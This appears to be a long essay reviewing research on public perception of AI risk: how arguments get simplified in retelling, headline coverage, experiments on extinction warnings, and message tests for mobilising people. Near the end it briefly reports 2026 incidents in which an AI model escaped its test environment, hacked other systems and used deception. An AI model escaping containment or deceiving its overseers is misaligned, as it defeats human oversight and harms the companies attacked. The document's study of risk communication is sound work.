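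Some parts of the argument are also probably more likely to survive retelling than others, and this matters more for the claim. The short version consists roughly of three parts: developers may build much more capable systems, the systems may have goals that nobody intended, and precautions would help. If every part has a 70% chance of surviving each retelling, the chance that exactly those three remain after three retellings is only about 1%. If those three each have a 90% chance and the others 50%, it rises to about 26%. Heavy loss alone therefore rarely produces the short version. The claim depends on people dropping the expert dispute, the importance of how people use AI and the danger of concentrated power much more readily than the rest.

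The experiments support only some of that pattern. Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in how fast people lost different categories of information, such as side effects and personal anecdotes. Tone did matter, so a statement that a disaster may be improbable should fade faster than a statement that it may happen. But Jagiello and Hills counted any mention of reducing a risk as positive, including a sentence about the government regulating radioactive waste. "Testing before release would reduce the danger" would therefore count as positive too, and should also fade quickly. Going by these results, people who hear an argument that has been retold many times should hear about the danger but often not the remedy. If they still want someone to control AI, many of them must have thought of that themselves or heard it elsewhere.

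It is harder to predict whether the sixth part, that some precautions concentrate power, will survive retelling. The claim is alarming, which should help people remember it. But the danger it describes comes from the precautions, so it makes little sense to a listener who has already forgotten them.

### What the news reports

News organisations reach far more people than any chain of conversations, and a headline can give them all the same starting point. Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 by theme. The largest group, 37%, warned of impending danger. Another 26% explained a product or reported an update to it, 13% described a useful application of AI, and 11% reported errors or misuse. The number of headlines grew from 38 in January to 195 in May, so readers saw more of every kind, including warnings.

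The 37% includes headlines about other dangers as well as extinction. The examples include the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" and one that mentions Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Sensational tabloids do not account for the figure, since warnings made up 47% of the headlines from The Times and 29% of those from the Daily Mail, though the Mail's share rests on only about 30 headlines. Roe and Perkins suggest that such coverage could lead the public to see AI as a threat that needs immediate and wide-ranging regulation. They did not measure readers' opinions, and they read only the headlines, not the articles, which may have contained some of the missing qualifications.

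A much larger analysis, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found more attention to harms within society. It drew on 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and used GPT-4o to find those that described an effect of AI and to sort the harmful effects into standard categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common, while problems in how people interact with AI systems received less attention. Polls similarly find more concern about jobs than about extinction. The sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, so it represents free news better than the press as a whole.

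In the American part of the sample, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. Allaham and colleagues also found politicised language in this coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) describes earlier research on the question as mixed, and Roe and Perkins found few differences between left-leaning and right-leaning British newspapers. If American outlets cover different risks for different audiences, their readers have already heard different stories before they retell them, which could contribute to the partisan gap that has begun to appear in the polls.

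An experiment from August 2026 gives better evidence that coverage affects readers. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* compared coverage that stressed the risks of using generative AI for health advice with coverage that stressed the benefits. People who saw the risk version rated the technology as considerably riskier, whatever else the researchers told them about it. Their concern fell when the AI performed better than expected. Because no group saw balanced coverage, the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from the risk version raising perceived risk and how much from the benefit version lowering it.

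*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 academics in 2020, who described the dominant stories about AI as polarised between threat and miracle cure. They blamed the media, science fiction and large technology companies, all of which benefit from attention. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that this is expert opinion, and they did not measure the stories themselves. A quarter of British headlines about AI simply explained a product, which suggests that the experts overlooked some routine coverage.

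### When a shorter version is good enough

None of this proves that the public ends up with the wrong idea. Someone who tells a friend to wear a seat belt leaves out the probability of a crash, the quality of the evidence and the rare cases where a belt does harm, but none of those details would change what the friend should do. A fair test of a simplification is whether people who hear it would make the same decision as people who heard the full argument. The experiments count lost statements, which doesn't show whether the decision would be the same.

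Experts also decide what to leave out, often before anyone else hears about a risk. In 1984 the American Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Amid public concern about food and water, it concentrated on exposure through those two, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Kasperson and colleagues point out that politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water but not from air. The experts who organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI similarly chose not to give a probability. Even Chubb and colleagues, who call for more nuanced stories, use the phrase "AI story crisis" in their title, then concede that "crisis" may not be the most accurate description.

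Kasperson and colleagues also reject the idea that experts know the true risk and the public has a distorted view of it. Technical analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by its harm, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people counts the same as the certain death of one. Most people also care whether those exposed had a choice, whether anyone can influence the outcome and how bad the worst case is. They may forget the probability of an AI disaster but remember that it might be impossible to stop, which many would consider more important.

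That defence works better for some parts of the argument than for others. A person who remembers only that AI may be dangerous and that testing would help will probably support testing, as most people who know all six parts would. Forgetting the sixth part starts to matter when the choice is between precautions, such as outside testing and a licence that only a few companies could obtain. Legislators face that choice directly, though voters seldom do, and the senators who questioned Altman in 2023 had heard about the danger of concentrated power.

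## Do warnings of extinction change what people believe?

Human extinction is the most alarming thing anyone says about AI, so people who retell the argument are more likely to keep that part than most of the rest. Some critics think that people who worry about a future catastrophe will pay less attention to the harm AI is already doing. Since 2023 researchers have tested this by giving people short texts about AI and then asking what they believe. Reading about extinction makes people slightly more worried about catastrophe but does not seem to make them less worried about anything else.

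### The worry about distraction

The journal Nature published one of the best-known versions of this criticism in a 2023 editorial. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings investment to technology firms and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, told the journal that industry leaders were in effect deciding through their letters who counted as an expert. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, likewise thought that talk of annihilation raised the status of the people closest to AI and suggested "easier rules they'd love to play by".

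*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates this criticism as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

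They found little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played down the risks. And more concern about one danger does not always mean less concern about another.

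Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A person worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so critics may not see the paper as neutral.

### Five headlines at a time

The distraction hypothesis is easiest to test on individual opinion. If it is correct, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about present harms than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States.

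One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, that presented AI as an existential threat. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

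Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting data. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably look significant by chance at the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the researchers also calculated adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard. (A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect.) The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

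| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
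| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings changed beliefs about catastrophe slightly. A rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest not changing their answer. Even after reading about extinction, participants worried more about immediate harms than existential ones. They thought immediate harms were more likely to happen and AI was more capable of causing them.

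The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This result missed the cut-off by only a thousandth. A stronger reason to discount it is that the third study, which was larger, measured perceived impact again and found a tiny change in the opposite direction. Of the seven estimates for immediate harms, six are positive, and the only one that clearly passes the adjusted test is an increase.

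The distraction argument is about limited attention, which ratings do not measure well, because someone can rate two dangers nine out of ten and still spend all her time on one of them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, and in some of the studies they asked about a petition for responsible AI development and about AI policies. But they judged the distraction hypothesis on the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, so their conclusion is about people's beliefs rather than the rules people want. In its press release, the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, cautiously said that discussion of future dangers does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

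Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him distinguishing individuals' opinions, which the experiments measured, from the work of the advocacy groups that influence policy. An extinction warning could leave the public's concern about bias intact and still take funding or politicians' time away from groups that work on it. Narayanan did not think this had happened either, and believed the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to work together.

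The LessWrong post makes the opposite complaint, that concerns associated with AI ethics have made American officials hostile to the word "safety" and less willing to listen to warnings about extinction. It offers no data for this. One commenter pointed out that talk of present harms could weaken concern about extinction even if, as the paper concludes, extinction warnings don't weaken concern about present harms. Another suspected that the result holds mainly for people with only a superficial interest, since committed members of each camp often dismiss the other.

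### Fearful and hopeful warnings

Headlines leave little room for conditions or remedies, but a longer article can include them. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student tested three articles on 1,200 Americans. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fearful version discussed only the risks. The hopeful version described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of the articles.

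The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% gave existential risk the highest score on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. These readers were also about a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest score.

The dissertation also measured support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of each article supported the agency more than the control group did. The study's best-known result is that support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. People who felt more afraid supported regulation more. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this because readers found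 it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work.

Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a different pattern. The fearful article raised it the most, and feeling hopeful reduced it. This makes sense, since a person who thinks precautions will work has less reason to want development to stop.

The four-link claim implies that people who read only about the danger should want more control than people who also read about remedies. They were more supportive of a pause, but a fuller version of the argument produced at least as much support for a new regulatory agency as the alarming version did. None of the articles was designed to test the six-part argument, so the study can't show how a warning about concentrated power would have affected that support.

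This evidence is preliminary. The student wrote all three articles, with only one for each tone, so something other than fear or hope could explain the differences between them. The student also acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

Concrete detail can make a warning more effective too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, the UK and Australia each read one story about AI risk. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories that relied on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction would kill billions of people rather than one identifiable person, which may partly explain why headlines about it have such modest effects. Greater concern may not lead people to act, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* expresses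 doubt that extinction warnings can build the public movement it advocates.

### Good news about AI

Favourable information changes beliefs as well. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a paragraph about AI and the environment. Some read a positive paragraph, with an estimate that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read a negative one, with a warning that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Attributing either paragraph's claims to a scientist rather than to the news made almost no difference.

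Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The control group's average belief about AI's effect on the environment was mildly positive, at 8.5. The positive text raised this by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4.

Opinions about regulation changed much less. The control group averaged 41.7 when asked whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, which is fairly strong support. The negative text raised this by 5.4 points. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.069). Only the version of the positive text attributed to the news had a significant effect, lowering support by 6.0 points. The paper's abstract overstates these results by saying without qualification that positive messages lowered support for regulation.

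In both directions, support for regulation moved only about a fifth as far as the belief did. People who read the positive text still supported stricter rules, with an average of about 37. They may have wanted AI companies to follow environmental rules whether or not AI helps the environment overall, just as someone can be glad that hospitals save lives and still want them inspected. The positive text did change some policy opinions, raising support for a government subsidy for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that support for the subsidy moved more because the subsidy closely matched the text's topic.

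Some effects spread well beyond energy. People who read the negative text became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no significant effect on this belief. However, people who read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, which has little to do with heating. Brodeur and colleagues infer that people group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, news about one kind of system can affect opinion of all the others, which makes it harder for the public to retain the careful argument's point that harm depends on how people use AI.

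Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who object to AI on moral grounds. Their attitudes to AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions tended to go together, as if they were judging a single thing. Most opponents of AI also said they wouldn't change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial. The researchers take this as a sign of moral conviction rather than a judgement about harms and benefits.

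This suggests that good news will have little effect on committed opponents, even if it changes the average opinion. But people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds, and some may tell a pollster that no evidence would matter just to express how strongly they feel. A better test would give these opponents strong evidence that a particular system was safe, then ask them again.

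### An hour of argument

These experiments all used brief texts, but people usually hear more about AI than a paragraph or five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines a longer exposure, a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why he expects advanced AI to cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing helps AI systems understand human values. The audience then asked questions.

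Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same survey before and after. It asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely without outside intervention. People chose between broad ranges, and 61% chose the same one both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 moved up. The average rose by only 6 points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the ranges were so broad.

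Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 9 gave a higher probability after the event and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have learned more from the counterarguments, but two people are too few to establish this.

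The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. By contrast, people who read either of Brodeur's texts felt less informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing. A short text may make readers notice how little they know, while an hour with a persuasive speaker may make them feel they understand the subject. If so, newcomers who hear the argument at greater length will not necessarily learn more of the doubts surrounding it, even when someone raises objections on stage.

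The event had no control group, and the audience had chosen to hear a talk based on a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The survey was anonymous, but people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may still feel some pressure to give one.

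Most of the other studies recorded what people believed after seeing one side of the issue. Outside an experiment, someone who reads about extinction may also see an advertisement for an AI assistant and hear a friend laugh at the idea on the same day. The Oxford student's mixed article is the closest test of conflicting messages, and its effect on perceived risk fell between those of the other two articles. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, as did Brodeur and colleagues. Paid participants probably read warnings more carefully than someone scrolling through the news. These studies also did not measure beliefs again weeks later to see whether the changes had lasted.

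By February 2024 newspapers had been printing warnings of extinction for about a year, so the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, including the control groups, had probably seen some already. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, which could be smaller than the effect of the first warnings. But YouGov's British polling from November 2023 suggests that the first warnings had little effect either.

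The Zurich experiments, the Oxford dissertation, Brodeur's experiment and the Harvard event all came before the AI break-ins of 2026 became public. Many readers in 2024 would have seen a headline about AI escaping human control as speculation. Such a headline may be more believable now that AI agents have attacked real companies, but it may also have less effect on people who have already read weeks of news about the break-ins. Repeating the 2024 experiment with the same headlines would help show which.

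## Which warnings make people willing to act?

A warning can make someone more worried about AI without leading them to act. Politicians are more likely to notice a petition or a crowded meeting than an opinion that nobody acts on, so whether public alarm leads to law depends partly on which warnings lead people to act. Two recent studies, one American and one British, compared warnings about different AI harms. Warnings about extinction ranked last in both, but the results for warnings about jobs differed. There is little direct evidence for the usual explanations of why people respond weakly to warnings about extinction.

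### Choosing between eighteen messages

Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues describe the American study in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling.

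This method, maximum difference scaling, gets a lot of information from each answer. If someone shown messages A, B, C and D picks A as the best and D as the worst, she prefers A to the other three, and B and C to D. Her answer therefore gives five of the six possible comparisons, all but B against C. She also can't call everything highly important, whereas respondents could when AP-NORC asked about the government's aims for AI.

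The simplest way to turn these choices into a score is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). If people chose a message as "most compelling" 1,200 times and "least compelling" 500 times, it would score (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. A message that people chose equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

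Such scores show only relative appeal. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are as a whole. The ranking could look the same whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did. People found the other messages more compelling than the one in last place, but that message may still have had some effect.

Warnings about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. The messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their appeal depended least on the wording. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk had the lowest average. Existential risk was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it came last in every group.

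Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, which many people can see around them, so the ranking doesn't simply favor present harms over distant catastrophes. Wording also made a difference. One mental health message, which described AI as a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that the theme's average would rise to zero without it. With only three messages per theme, different messages about extinction might have scored better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

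The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public. This is the kind of message testing that Andrew Ng complained about. The results support the strategy the researchers recommend, and their aim could have influenced which messages they wrote and how they interpreted the results. But they regard extinction as a real risk, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail.

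### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested willingness to act more directly in a March 2026 randomised trial. It had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits their freedom to pick convenient results afterwards. Participants could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did.

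On the trial's combined index of how strongly each harm mobilised people, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

A score of 100 seems to mark the strongest harm in the trial, which was environmental harm. The scores are not percentages of people, since most participants did not sign the petition. Extinction came last but still scored 14, so the index may compare each harm with a baseline, such as the willingness of people who read no warning.

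If so, a large gap in the index could come from a small gap in behaviour. Suppose 24% of people are willing to act without a warning, 25% after reading about extinction and 31% after reading about environmental harm. The extinction warning adds one percentage point and the environmental warning adds seven. Extinction would then score about 14 to the environment's 100, because its warning adds one-seventh as much, although only six more people in every hundred would act after the environmental warning than after the extinction one.

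The petition signing rate of over a quarter covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show how large the real gap was. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek money, Social Change Lab planned for eight groups. If the final trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and two groups' signing rates would have to differ by about six percentage points for the difference to be clearly more than chance.

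Some participants may also have needed little persuasion. According to *UK Compass*, a study of British attitudes to AI, people who favour regulation are more politically active and more likely to vote than those who don't. A warning might prompt people who already favour regulation to act without changing their minds.

Signing a petition during a survey takes much less effort than finding a campaign, going to a meeting and returning the next month. Social Change Lab's proposal lists the possibility that messages which work in an experiment will fail in the real world. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a more realistic test, a randomised experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. It compared urgent instructions with polite invitations in advertisements for local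 climate events. A similar trial of AI warnings would better show what people do outside a survey.

Social Change Lab has an interest in mobilisation too. Its proposal promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately, and its opinion piece in Waging Nonviolence (2025) called for credible, passionate people who could describe AI threats in human terms "and move us to act". Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, and a sceptic might wonder whether an organisation with links to climate activism would write its best material about the environment. Registering the plan in advance does not rule that out, because researchers can register weak messages as well as strong ones.

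### Why jobs lead in one study and not in the other

| | American message test | British trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Task | Choose the best and worst of four short messages, 15 times | Read about AI harms |
| Outcome | Which messages people found most compelling | Willingness to act, including signing a petition |
| Strongest harm | Jobs | Environmental harm |
| Position of jobs | First of six themes | 58 on an index where the strongest harm scored 100 |
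| Weakest harm | Existential risk | Extinction |

National circumstances may help explain the disagreement. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that inflation and rising living costs made job losses feel immediate to Americans, who also have weaker labour protections than people in many European countries. But the King's College London poll found that Britons worry about jobs too. If country matters, it may affect what people think they can do about job losses more than how much they fear them.

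The difference in tasks seems more important. Someone who sees four messages side by side may choose the one about jobs because it is the most believable, and still not act on it. The American researchers found signs of this in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the danger to their own jobs as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who thought he could do nothing to control AI, reacted similarly. This resignation fits the jobs message's middling score in Britain better than its first place in the American test.

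The two studies also tested different sets of warnings. Environmental harm, which came first in the British trial, was not among the six American themes. Children were one of the two strongest themes in the United States, but the British trial did not cover their use of AI companions. A harm can rank first in one study and lower in another simply because the second study includes a stronger warning.

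Readers may also have learned something new from the environmental warnings. In the American experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who had read nothing thought that AI was mildly good for the environment, so a warning could change their views considerably. Many people already expect AI to take jobs and will learn less from a warning about that. This evidence is only suggestive, because it is American and the result it might explain is British. An environmental warning can also draw attention to something people can act on, such as the planned data centres that local groups have protested against.

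To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same messages to people in both countries, asking half of them to rank the messages and half to decide whether to sign a petition. Social Change Lab proposed experiments in the United States as well as Britain.

Research on climate change gives another reason to expect disagreement, because the most effective approach depended on the action being encouraged. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Approaches that stressed social relevance worked best for getting people to share news articles and petitions. Those that made people think about the future worked best for getting them to donate, volunteer or change their own habits, such as driving less.

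Warnings may not be the best way to get people to act. A Stanford study of 31,324 US residents tested 17 ways of encouraging climate action, and The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reported that positive messages drove people to act together. In the American AI test, however, messages about jobs and children did better when they stressed risk than when they appealed to consensus. Neither AI study examined hope as closely as the Oxford student's experiment did.

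### Three explanations for the weak response to extinction

Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods, so that result is more secure than any of their findings about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues explain it with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, have a poor intuition for exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that applying these ideas to AI is "inferential", since no experiment has shown these effects in responses to AI.

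Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated AI as slightly more capable of existential harm after reading about such harm, and the Oxford student's frightening article raised support for a pause. These findings count against the argument about death, which comes from terror management theory. According to this theory, reminders of mortality make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to what they already believe. If that were the main response to extinction warnings, people who read them should become no more worried, or even less worried.

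People do not avoid every AI story about death either. The American paper compares worldwide Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even around the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news reports about deaths linked to chatbots, including those of two teenagers, and searches for "AI regulation" rose alongside them in August 2025. A defender of the theory could reply that a stranger's death does not remind readers of their own, but the researchers say such stories affect parents because they can easily imagine losing a child. Searches are also a poor measure of willingness to act, as the researchers concede, because people look up whatever is in the news.

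Exponential growth is hard to picture because each step multiplies the previous one. Something that doubles every six months becomes 4 times as large in a year and 1,024 times as large in five years. Someone who extends the first year's growth in a straight line would expect it to be only 16 times as large after five years. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this difficulty makes fast-moving stories such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the rapid arrival of very powerful AI, feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss.

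This bias is real, but it doesn't explain the ranking well. Warnings that AI will soon replace large numbers of workers also depend on rapid progress, yet jobs came first in the American test. Most Americans already think AI is developing too quickly, though they may badly underestimate how far it will get in five years.

The argument about personal reference fits the results better. It relies on the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. People with jobs can imagine losing them, and parents can imagine fearing for their children, but nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. However, the self-reference effect is a finding about memory, so applying it to political action requires a further assumption.

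Some of the paper's own results suggest that people respond to harm well beyond their own lives. Respondents aged 65 and over with adult children were among the most receptive to messages about jobs, although many people of that age have retired. Respondents without children ranked the messages about children second. The paper also recommends approaching "World Guardians", a group it identified from Seismic's five-country opinion survey. These people feel that their jobs are fairly safe but worry about society and future generations, and they vote and sign petitions at high rates. They seem to need a reason to care about the people affected, even if they are not affected themselves.

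The experiment on vivid stories gives no clear support to the idea that a warning must focus on one person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that readers found stories about an identifiable victim less vivid than stories about groups, but then describes this result as agreeing with earlier research in which single victims provoke the stronger emotional response.

A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely. In the ABC News poll, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of widespread job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. People can sensibly spend less effort on a danger that seems improbable without any special psychological defence. The American paper also cites research showing that the public and experts consider catastrophic AI risks unlikely, but presents this as confirmation of the psychological barriers. If disbelief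 is the main reason, warnings of extinction should be much more effective among people who already think it is probable. Researchers could check this by asking participants how likely they think extinction is before showing them the warnings, then comparing the responses of those who gave high and low estimates.

Anger may matter as well. Flinders University's *Climate change outrage fires up protests* (2026) reports on a study of more than 580 Australian adults and links collective action to people's sense of justice and identity. When a company's data centre raises local power bills, residents have someone to blame and a reason to feel unfairly treated. Extinction would harm everyone, including the people who caused it, so the unfairness is less obvious. But warnings about extinction often blame AI companies too, and the Australian study was about the climate, so applying its findings to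 AI is a guess.

### *The Day After*

The 1983 American television film *The Day After* showed the effects of a nuclear war on ordinary people in and around Kansas City. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public. Its effect complicates the view that the public cannot respond to existential threats, because nuclear war also threatens human survival. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate this objection.

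They reply that nuclear war, unlike AI takeover, had a history that made it concrete to audiences in 1983. Schoolchildren learned about the nuclear attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the Second World War, when bombing destroyed cities across Europe and Asia. People who remembered that war had also led the earlier campaigns that produced nuclear treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

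The reply reasonably defends the argument about personal reference, but it weakens the argument about death. If reminders of death make people turn away, a film about mass death should have driven its audience away whether or not they remembered the war. The reply also overstates what most American viewers had in common, since few had lived in a city under bombardment. The film showed them one, in a familiar part of their own country.

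A film might do the same for AI. *The Terminator* already exists, but the American paper raises the concern that killer robots and heroic rescuers leave people thinking that AI takeover belongs in superhero stories. A more useful film would have to show a danger that viewers found plausible, which is harder because there has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to base it on.

*Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post that argues for a public campaign on AI risk, gives organisers more of the credit for the response to nuclear weapons. In its account, nuclear war was an abstract fear to policymakers in the 1950s until the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and, later, the Nuclear Freeze Movement made it a crisis the public cared about. It credits this pressure for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles of 1987. Governments had other reasons to sign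 these treaties, so we can't tell from this history how much the campaigns achieved. But it suggests that memories of war were not enough without organisations that gave frightened people something to do.

### Starting with a nearby harm

The AI break-ins of July 2026 gave campaigners a real event to point to, but the American test and the British trial both came earlier. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

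The most persuasive story began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then turned to the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and used deception. It covered future problems only after that, starting with catastrophes that humans might cause. Engagious found that this order worked with conservative and liberal men and women.

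This fits the idea that people take catastrophe more seriously once they know of a real example. But turning a dial is even easier than signing a petition, and focus groups are usually too small to represent a country. A story can also succeed because of its opening, even if the catastrophe at the end adds little. Testing the same story with and without its ending would show whether listeners had accepted the warning or only tolerated it.

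The strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* similarly moves from near harms to distant ones. Its proponents want people to press for action on harms they already care about, such as chatbots that endanger children. They hope politicians will respond with testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause.

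A campaign like this would complicate the claim that the public demands control because it has heard a crude version of the extinction argument. A parent who joined it might want strict rules for AI without ever having heard that argument. Campaigners would have replaced it with a different one before people could repeat it without its conditions. Some groups brief legislators directly, so they don't need a mass audience.

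The replacement may also produce different rules. Parents who are angry about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing about a system that escapes from a laboratory. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could stall at parental controls or symbolic bans, or provoke the industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic.

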